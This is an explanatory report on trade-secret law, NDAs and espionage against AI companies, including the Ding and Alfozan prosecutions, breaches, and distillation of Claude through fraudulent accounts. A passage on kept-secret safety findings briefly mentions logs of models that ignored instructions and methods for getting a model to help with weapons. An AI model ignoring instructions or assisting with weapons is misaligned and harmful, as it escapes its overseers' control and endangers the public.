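# Secrecy and Confidentiality Agreements as a Defence Against Espionage in AI Companies

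## What do AI companies keep secret, and what makes it legally protected?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of their work confidential. Their staff sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to reveal specified information. Managers restrict which employees can see which projects, and the companies publish little about how they train their models. They say they are guarding against rivals and foreign spies. The threat is real, and US prosecutors have charged engineers with stealing AI secrets. But secrecy also makes it harder for regulators to learn what a model can do, for scientists to check results, and for employees to tell outsiders about something worrying they have seen.

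That conflict is sharper for some secrets than for others, because AI companies' secrets differ a good deal in how they get out and who benefits.

### The kinds of secret

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text, code and images, gradually adjusting the numbers to improve the model's answers. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Because a thief has to copy that particular file, a company can keep it on a few servers, keep it off laptops and monitor who opens it.

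Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how about designing and training models, exist in several forms at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads. A thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. Some of these secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but those that fit into a few sentences can be the most valuable. Experts at the study's workshop said that an idea like the one behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, could leak through casual conversation at a party.

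Stolen weights and stolen methods also benefit a thief differently. Stolen weights work immediately, but they are a single model that newer ones will overtake. Using a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. With those resources, the method improves every later model. The gains from better methods are large. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic improvements halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

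Training data falls between weights and methods in how easily a person could memorise it. The raw collection is far too large, but a list of the sources, their proportions and the filtering rules might fill a page. Product plans (release dates, prices, planned features) are easy to give away in conversation, and they lose most of their value on launch day, when they become public. A launch can also show rivals that a method works, as happened when one company first sold a model that reasons at length before it answers.

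AI companies also keep safety findings and incident records secret, such as results of tests for dangerous abilities, logs of models that ignored instructions, and reports of break-ins. A working method for getting a model to help with a weapon is dangerous in anybody's hands, while a memo showing that managers dismissed a warning would mainly harm the managers. The same NDA may cover both, which causes much of the dispute over secrecy in AI companies.

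### Four kinds of loss

People use the word "leak" for four quite different events.

- Espionage means obtaining a company's secrets covertly or by deception, for a competitor or a foreign state. The spy may be a hacker on another continent or an employee whom an intelligence service has recruited.
- An employee may move to a rival and use there what they learned. Often nobody has stolen anything, since the employee came by the knowledge honestly and much of it is ordinary professional skill. It can shade into theft, though. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, describe disputes in which AI companies accuse former staff of taking model-related secrets in their last days at work.
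- An employee may pass information to a journalist or a safety group. The recipient usually wants to expose something about the company's conduct and has no plan to build a competing model.
- Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. It takes no insider and no stolen file. The distiller puts a great many questions to the public product and trains on the answers.

Secrecy works much better against some of these threats than others. An NDA can deter an employee who expects to live within reach of a court, but it does almost nothing to deter a foreign hacker. Employees' silence does little to prevent distillation, because distillation uses the outputs of the product that the company sells. A rule strict enough to keep every document from newspapers also keeps those documents from safety researchers.

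### The legal test

A company keeps a trade secret to itself rather than registering it, and learns for certain whether a court will recognise the secret only when it sues someone.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows the owner of a trade secret to sue in federal court. Section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

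The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states write into their national law, sets three conditions for protecting information as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

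Under both laws, whether information is secret depends on what people in the trade know. Until 2016 the American test was whether "the public" knew the information; Congress changed this to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. This limits what AI companies can protect. A training trick that engineers at every large laboratory already use is not a trade secret, even if no layperson has heard of it.

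Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, a novel combination of information can be a trade secret even if every item in it is generally known. Training data can fit this description well, since the web pages are public but the selection and filtering are not. Under the same instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but skills and talents that the employee has developed cannot. The European Union's trade secrets directive likewise leaves workers free to use experience and skills that they honestly acquired on the job. In AI research, the line between facts and skills is hard to draw. Knowing that a particular setting works is knowledge of a fact, and having a feel for which settings are worth trying is a skill, but a researcher probably acquires that skill by learning hundreds of such facts.

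Safety findings may not always qualify as trade secrets. American law requires that someone else be able to profit from the information. The record of a failed experiment can meet that condition, since a rival who reads it can avoid repeating the experiment. A memo showing that the company ignored a warning is a harder case, because it would embarrass the company without improving anyone else's model. The EU Trade Secrets Directive is in one way more favourable to companies, since its preamble counts information as commercially valuable if unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests or strategic position. But it also requires courts to dismiss claims against people who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Because an NDA is a contract, it can cover information that is not a trade secret, so what employees sign matters as much as the statutes.

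### Why everybody signs

Neither law lists what counts as reasonable measures. Judges decide case by case, and NDAs have become the usual evidence that a company took such measures. A signed agreement puts the employee on notice that the information is secret, and it creates the duty of confidentiality that makes a later disclosure unlawful.

US appeals courts have differed on how much weight to give confidentiality agreements. The Second Circuit rejected a claim by Turret Labs because the company had not pointed to any agreement that obliged its customer, or that customer's own customers, to keep the alleged secret, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Reminds Practitioners That a Plausible Claim for Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2022). The judges wrote that, for that type of secret, the analysis "will often focus on who is given access" and on confidentiality agreements. In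 *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd. v. Mayer* (2025), the Fourth Circuit revived a claim that a lower court had dismissed, holding that a confidentiality clause in employment contracts was enough for the claim to go forward. The clause would probably not be enough to win, because a jury would want to see more than a signed agreement, according to IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection*.

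A missing signature does not always defeat a claim either. Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA?* covers *WeightPack v. Mitchell*, a July 2026 ruling in Virginia that let a claim proceed against a former employee who had never signed anything. Still, lawyers at the firm Finnegan conclude from recent decisions that passwords and two-factor authentication are not enough by themselves, and that everyone with access needs a confidentiality agreement. IPWatchdog lists getting only some key employees to sign among the failures that have led owners to lose their cases.

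Courts do not require perfect security. In a leading decision, *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, the court wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", because extravagant precautions would use up the gains from innovation. Confidentiality agreements cost little, however, and a company has a good legal reason to make every employee sign a broad one even if no spy has ever targeted it. The existence of such agreements is therefore very weak evidence of how much espionage the company faces.

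### Independent discovery, and why companies seldom rely on patents

Trade-secret law deliberately leaves some ways of getting a secret lawful. Under the U.S. Code, "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. The European rule is similar, and its preamble explains that nobody should have an exclusive right to know-how, in order to foster innovation and competition.

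Distillation is hard to classify under these laws. Someone who queries a public product looks much like a customer studying something they bought, which both laws allow. But European law lets a contract prohibit reverse engineering, and a company's terms of service may do that. A distiller who opens accounts under false names could also be accused of misrepresentation.

Independent discovery matters a great deal in AI because many teams work on the same problems with similar tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks, and others perhaps for years. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) notes that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads.

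A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, generally including those who invented it independently, for about twenty years from filing. In return, the application is published, normally eighteen months after filing. Many firms think the protection isn't worth the disclosure, and thought so long before the current AI industry existed. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The laboratories rated secrecy as effective for about half of their innovations, for both products and production processes. They rated patents as effective for about a third of product innovations and under a quarter of process innovations. For products, they rated being first to market about as effective as secrecy.

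The survey is old and did not include AI companies, so it supports only the general pattern. But a training method is a kind of production process, so the same reasons apply. A rival would use the method inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner could not see it, and some training techniques leave no obvious trace in the finished model. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, and they have put many algorithms in that category.

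### A worked example

Suppose a company, Alder, discovers a training recipe that cuts the cost of training a certain model from $100 million to $70 million. Every ingredient has appeared in some published paper, but nobody else has combined them, and a rival would need to spend about $12 million on experiments to do so.

The recipe is a technique, which is the kind of information the law can protect, whether it exists in a file or in an engineer's memory. It has economic value to others, since any competitor planning a run of that size could save $30 million. It is not readily ascertainable, because $12 million of experiments is a serious obstacle. Alder's claim would fail on this point if a competent engineer could have inferred the recipe from the model's public behaviour in an afternoon. The remaining requirement is that Alder took reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret. Forty people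 know it. If all forty signed NDAs, the code sits in a restricted repository and leavers hand back their laptops, Alder has a strong case on this requirement. If eight of them never signed and somebody pasted the recipe into a company-wide chat, a defence lawyer would attack those lapses first.

Now suppose an engineer takes the recipe to a competitor, Birch, which knows where it came from and uses it for one run. Alder can sue for the $30 million Birch saved and, if the court finds the conduct wilful and malicious, for up to twice that amount on top, a maximum of $90 million in total. Birch would argue that it could have found the recipe itself, so the theft saved it only the $12 million the experiments would have cost.

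A third company, Cedar, has had no contact with Alder. It spends its own $12 million, finds the same recipe and publishes it. Cedar has broken no law, but Alder no longer has a trade secret, and anyone may use the recipe. Alder can still pursue Birch over the earlier run, but in Europe Birch could have any interim ban on its use of the recipe lifted, because Birch did not cause the loss of the secret. If Cedar had instead published a stolen copy, Alder would still have lost the secret. It would have a claim against Cedar, but not against a reader who had no reason to suspect the theft.

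With a valid patent, Alder could have demanded royalties from Cedar, even though Cedar had made the discovery independently, if Alder could prove what Cedar was running in its data centres. Patenting would also have made the recipe public within eighteen months.

Eighteen months is a long time in AI. If algorithmic progress halves the computing needed every eight months, the field as a whole achieves a 30% saving in 8 × log₂(1/0.7) months, or a little over four. Rivals will not necessarily find this particular recipe in that time, and Alder may be able to combine its saving with everyone else's. But the calculation suggests that a secret worth $30 million a run puts its owner about four months ahead.

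## How much espionage do AI companies face?

The two best-documented cases of insiders secretly collecting information at a leading AI company both reached the federal court in San Francisco. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China, but the judge later threw out the espionage part of the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is awaiting trial for secretly recording meetings. Prosecutors have not charged him with theft or spying. Outsiders have also broken into company systems, and the US and Chinese governments are arguing over Chinese companies that train models on the answers of American models.

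People try to steal AI companies' secrets, but it is much harder to say how often they do so for a foreign government. Prosecutors have not proved in either court case that the defendant was acting for one.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Prosecutors alleged in the 2025 indictment that he took more than 1,000 files, and at the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

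The files described Google's hardware and software for training AI, including its own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would not have let a thief run any of Google's models, but a company that already had money, chips and engineers could have used them to build a better data centre for training its own models.

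Around June 2022, weeks after the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese firm, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and contains the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

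In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It also carries a longer maximum sentence, 15 years a count instead of 10.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of the necessary intent, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In June he had called it a "real stretch" to say that a reasonable jury could have found that intent (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*).

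Timing helped Ding a good deal, because the judge's order concerned what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. He did not apply to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technology talent until late 2023, months after the uploads had ended. His incompetence seems to have helped him too. According to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

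After the acquittal, the best-known case of Chinese espionage against an AI company is, as the law now stands, a case of an employee stealing for his own start-up. The acquittal doesn't show that the Chinese government had no interest in the files.

Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Federal sentencing ranges for theft rise steeply with the victim's financial loss, so the court probably attributed little measurable loss to Google. At the hearing the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen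 effort". That seems inconsistent with "feeble", though someone who steals files brazenly may still be unable to make good use of them.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury, so the sanctions add little to what the trial established.

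### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder in a San Francisco conference room where executives met with each other and with government officials. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had put the device there about two days earlier and encrypted its contents.

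Suspicion fell on Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and permanent US resident who had joined the company in July 2025. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed him near it, and he was not authorised to use it. Staff then installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television in early October. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest.

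A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for unlawful interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He was not charged with trade-secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out. To convict him, the government doesn't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to pass them to anybody. He has pleaded not guilty.

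**What he allegedly obtained.** The attempt at first appeared to have failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*, OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, and its investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card.

By late November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. He had apparently sorted the audio files by date, renamed them by subject, and uploaded at least some to an online storage service, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He also had a photograph of what looked like the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company, marked confidential. The recordings totalled more than 160 hours and included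 at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting.

These recordings were made throughout September, but the device behind the television was installed only around the 28th. If both dates are right, he must have had another way of recording. Prosecutors say his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

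OpenAI's statement about weights and code could still be accurate, because listening in on a meeting wouldn't reveal model weights. But executives discuss release plans, negotiations and research priorities in meetings, and they could also mention an algorithmic secret that fits into a few sentences. An eavesdropper could therefore collect secrets that file-access controls don't cover.

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join an AI initiative. He agreed but said he would wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He also repeatedly used an internal OpenAI tool to look up the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Prosecutors say he was also in contact with the communications minister.

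An agent collecting information for a government might behave like this. A well-connected engineer might too, if he hoped to go home to a senior job and wanted to know how the talks were going, although that wouldn't explain the recorder. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. One lawyer has asked the public not to draw conclusions from his nationality.

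The government's position has been unclear. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November a prosecutor said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on his computer. Having such material doesn't mean he stole it, since engineers handle confidential information as part of their jobs. Much would depend on whether he was entitled to have it and whether anyone else received it.

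At that hearing Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials as a reason he might flee. The court was due to hear that motion on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

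### Break-ins from outside

Ding and Alfozan were employees, but in early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may well have been right, but the company was the victim of the theft and made this judgement alone, and outsiders could not examine it for more than a year. The intruder took algorithmic secrets, or at least conversation about them, without copying any code.

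In 2026 two security firms, Hacktron and Cathedral, got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that a way in existed, but not whether a spy had found it too. Security firms look for weaknesses as a business and gain customers by breaking into famous companies, so those companies probably attract more of their attention than others do. Still, a foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a small security firm, and it has no reason to announce what it finds.

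### Distillation, and whether it counts

Distillation involves far larger numbers than any of these cases. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Spreading the exchanges over so many accounts makes each one look ordinary, because the average is roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks.

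Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three in the West, accounts for about 1% of the total. A small number of well-chosen exchanges might still be valuable, so the count is a poor guide to what each company gained.

Distillation through false accounts is deceptive, but it's less clear that it counts as espionage, because the distillers may not have obtained a secret. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anybody who pays, and the distillers never see the weights or the training methods. But they want the model's ability, which cost a great deal to create and which the seller never agreed to hand over to a competitor. The case for calling it theft is strongest when distillers get a model to write out reasoning that its owner normally hides from customers.

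In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. AI companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the American complaint is about distilling somebody else's model against the terms of service. The technique isn't itself illegal, and breaking the terms of service is primarily a matter of contract.

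People also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. In a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Training the same model with and without the distilled data could settle this, but only the Chinese companies have what they need to do that, and they have little reason to publish the results.

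It seems better to count distillation separately, because adding 16 million exchanges to a handful of thefts would make espionage look enormous. Almost all of that total would involve a public product that no confidentiality agreement covers.

### What theft is worth to the thief

There is little public evidence on how much anyone has benefited from stolen AI secrets. The best measurement of industrial espionage comes from an earlier period and other industries. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson in the *American Economic Review*, studies East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which sent informants to collect technology from the West. The service's records of what they delivered have survived.

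Glitz and Meyersson used the records for 1970 to 1989 to measure how much stolen information each industry received. They compared this with the gap between West and East Germany in each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information, as we would expect if espionage worked. They estimate that without espionage the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

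This finding is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because intelligence services don't choose their targets at random. A government might send spies to industries it was already investing in, and those industries might have caught up anyway. The finding did hold up when Glitz and Meyersson allowed for several other ways technology could have reached East Germany.

East German industry benefited from the theft, but after two decades of systematic stealing it was still far behind West Germany's. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, so the number of files taken, which newspapers used to measure Ding's theft, may be a poor measure of a theft's importance. The returns were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. If that carries over to AI, stolen methods would be worth most to a rival that has nearly caught up and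 has the engineers to use them.

According to the study, espionage also seems to have crowded out East Germany's own research, presumably because managers saw less need to pay for discoveries that spies could deliver. A country that relies on stolen research can catch up but will find it hard to overtake, since it has nobody to copy once it is level with the leaders. Leading Chinese AI companies don't obviously fit this pattern, as several of them publish original research that American engineers read and use.

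Stealing from AI companies could benefit the thief either more or less than industrial espionage benefited East Germany. Stolen weights work at once, while a stolen factory process might take years to put into use. But an East German plant could use a good process for decades, far longer than most training methods stay ahead.

### What the public cases can't show

Everyone on this list was caught or went public, so they are not a representative sample. Ding uploaded files for almost a year. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, he recorded meetings for weeks before staff found one of his devices, reportedly during a routine check. A careful professional who took less and avoided investors and air travel would be much less likely to appear in court records.

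The number of known cases is weak evidence of how many insiders secretly collect information at AI companies, because any estimate depends almost entirely on the share that investigators catch. Two cases imply about four insiders if investigators catch half of them, and about forty if they catch one in twenty. There is no public evidence on which rate is closer to the truth.

Governments may know of some cases and keep them secret. An intelligence agency that discovers a foreign spy may prefer to watch the spy, or may be unable to prosecute without revealing how it found out. Companies stay silent too, as OpenAI did in 2023. Investors and customers don't like to hear about break-ins, and an AI company that tells governments it can be trusted with dangerous technology has another reason to keep quiet.

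Other people have reasons to exaggerate the threat. When the Justice Department announced the arrest of Alfozan, whom it had charged with illegal recording, the director of national intelligence said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", and praised President Trump for creating a Super Intelligence Force. Security vendors sell protection against spies. AI companies that accuse Chinese rivals of distillation are complaining about competitors, and some want tighter limits on chip exports to China. Companies can also cite espionage to justify confidentiality rules they would want anyway, to stop staff from taking knowledge to a rival or talking to reporters.

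An accusation can be true even if the accuser has one of these motives. OpenAI staff found a recorder, and a jury convicted Ding. The motives matter most for statements about the overall size of the threat, because these usually rest on evidence that outsiders can't check. The motives also conflict, since companies have an interest in hiding their own break-ins and officials have an interest in publicising them.

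## What do employees promise when they sign or swear confidentiality?

Everyone who works at xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, must sign its Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement. The main terms became public in August 2025, when xAI sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, and set out what he had signed in its *Complaint* (2025). Similar contracts are common across the technology industry. A few of the clauses discussed below do not appear in the complaint, and companies often include them only in the papers that employees sign when they leave.

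### The clauses

xAI's staff promise to protect "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. That includes trade secrets and source code, but also ideas, know-how and techniques, and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage.

The last item covers much more than trade-secret law does, because xAI could simply argue that the information was not public and that a competitor could have used it. The contract probably covers even a memo about an ignored safety warning. Such a memo may not be a trade secret, but a rival's sales team could use it.

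The duty applies "during and after" employment, and the published terms give no end date. Other companies often set a limit of a few years for ordinary confidential information and none for trade secrets. With no limit, a former employee has to work out whether each fact is still secret, which may depend on what rivals have discovered on their own. Staff may use or reveal confidential information only if their work requires it or a company officer expressly agrees, so a team leader's informal approval may not be enough.

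People who leave xAI must hand back every document, note and device containing confidential information. If any of it is on a personal laptop or account, they must give xAI a usable copy, permanently delete their own, and let the company inspect the system to check. xAI can also make them sign a termination certificate confirming that they have searched diligently and returned everything. The inspection is intrusive, since a personal laptop also holds family photographs and private messages, but without it the company would have to rely on the leaver's word. It can't cover what the leaver remembers.

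The invention-assignment part gives the company ownership of what employees create in their jobs. This supports the secrecy clauses, because an engineer who owned a training method could argue that he was free to take it with him. California law exempts inventions made entirely on an employee's own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless they relate to the employer's business or research. This exemption is narrow for AI researchers, since almost any weekend project in machine learning relates to an AI company's business.

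Some contracts add a non-solicitation clause, in which employees promise not to recruit former colleagues, or not to approach the company's customers, for about a year after they leave. Companies worry about losing colleagues this way because a team that moves together can rebuild a project without copying any files. California courts have struck down clauses of both kinds.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secret. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, but a former employee who accurately said that managers had rushed a product could still be breaking this promise. Companies usually ask for it when an employee leaves, in return for severance pay. Some companies also promise that named executives won't criticise the employee. It's hard to see how such a clause could hinder espionage, since a foreign intelligence service wants training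 methods and has little use for former employees' complaints.

Some agreements also forbid the signer to reveal their terms, or even that they exist. Employers have an ordinary reason for this in settlements, since the next person to negotiate could demand at least what the last one was paid. But when the agreement also has a non-disparagement clause, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is content or has promised not to complain. OpenAI's exit papers combined the two restrictions until 2024, and put departing employees' vested shares at stake. The law protects certain disclosures whatever a contract says, but a person who can't show the contract to anyone may not find that out.

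### What a company can do about a breach

By signing, xAI's employees agree that any violation, even a threatened one, would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", and that xAI may seek an injunction without posting a bond. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judges generally grant one early in a case only if money could not repair the harm later, and federal judges normally require the party that obtains it to provide security, such as a bond, in case the order turns out to be a mistake. The clause helps the company argue both points, though a judge doesn't have to accept it.

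Speed matters more than usual in these cases because a court can't restore a secret once it is out. Damages come later and are hard to calculate. xAI's lawyers wrote that the full harm from a breach might be impossible to assess.

For many engineers, the largest sum at stake is their equity. Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property in stages over several years. Employees dismissed for a leak normally lose their unvested shares, and some contracts let the company cancel or buy back vested shares too. People who have already sold their shares have less to lose. Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock in the weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors say Alfozan was waiting for his OpenAI shares to vest before he went home.

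### Keeping people away from rivals

A confidentiality clause lets a researcher join a competitor as long as they keep the old employer's secrets. That is hard to do when a secret has become part of how they think, and even harder for the old employer to check. A non-compete clause bars the researcher from working for a competitor for a set period.

Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026), a set of commentaries from a Boston law firm, reports that non-compete clauses are void for employees in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Since January 2024, employees there have been able to sue over these clauses even if they signed them in another state, and employers have had to tell staff that existing ones were void. Companies filed 1,552 new trade-secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20%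 more than the year before. According to the firm, only one study has directly tested whether California's ban drives employers there to sue for trade secrets instead, as many lawyers assume. It found that the apparent link fades after adjusting for the state's population.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some staff to six-month non-competes and some senior researchers to year-long ones, and paying them while they waited. Two Google researchers doing much the same work in London and California could therefore face very different restrictions when they resign.

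Paid waiting is the only contractual tool that deals with what researchers remember. The company can't make them forget, but it can pay them to wait until what they know is out of date. If a training secret puts its owner about four months ahead, as in the earlier example of Alder's recipe, six months of leave would outlast that lead. But skilled people sit idle during that leave. Ronald Gilson, a legal scholar, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers took ideas with them when they changed jobs.

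Waiting periods don't do much about spies, who can send secrets abroad without changing jobs.

### xAI against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024, when it had about 20 engineers, and signed the agreement the same day. He worked on Grok and had access to all of the company's technology. xAI alleged that on 25 July 2025, the day he received the money from his second share sale, he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal system, and then deleted his browser history and system logs. He had accepted a job at OpenAI, and he resigned on 28 July.

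On 1 August he signed the termination certificate. xAI said it relied on his word and let him leave without investigating further. Ten days later staff found the transfer in a routine review of security logs. By xAI's account, a certificate meant to protect the company had helped delay the discovery. It also gave xAI extra grounds to sue, for fraud and for breach of a second contract.

According to the complaint, Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement and at two meetings with his lawyer present. He then signed an authorisation letting investigators examine his accounts, but the password for the most important one was missing. He had changed it a week earlier, on the day xAI's demand letter arrived, and his lawyer said Li couldn't remember it. xAI sued on 28 August.

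Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every place where he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its material. California would not have enforced a non-compete against Li, but the order put him in a similar position while it lasted, and its end depended partly on xAI.

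Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer told the judge parts of the order could force his client to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects against. Lin therefore gave Li a chance to object before she decided whether to compel him. Even if a contract obliges an employee to open his laptop, a criminal investigation gives him a strong reason to refuse.

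The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. The court issued it on a preliminary showing and did not decide whether Li had broken the contract or the law.

### Why the claims against OpenAI failed

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left to join OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI (2025) said the suit continued a campaign of meritless lawsuits by Elon Musk, who runs xAI and co-founded OpenAI.

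Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had not sued them in this case.

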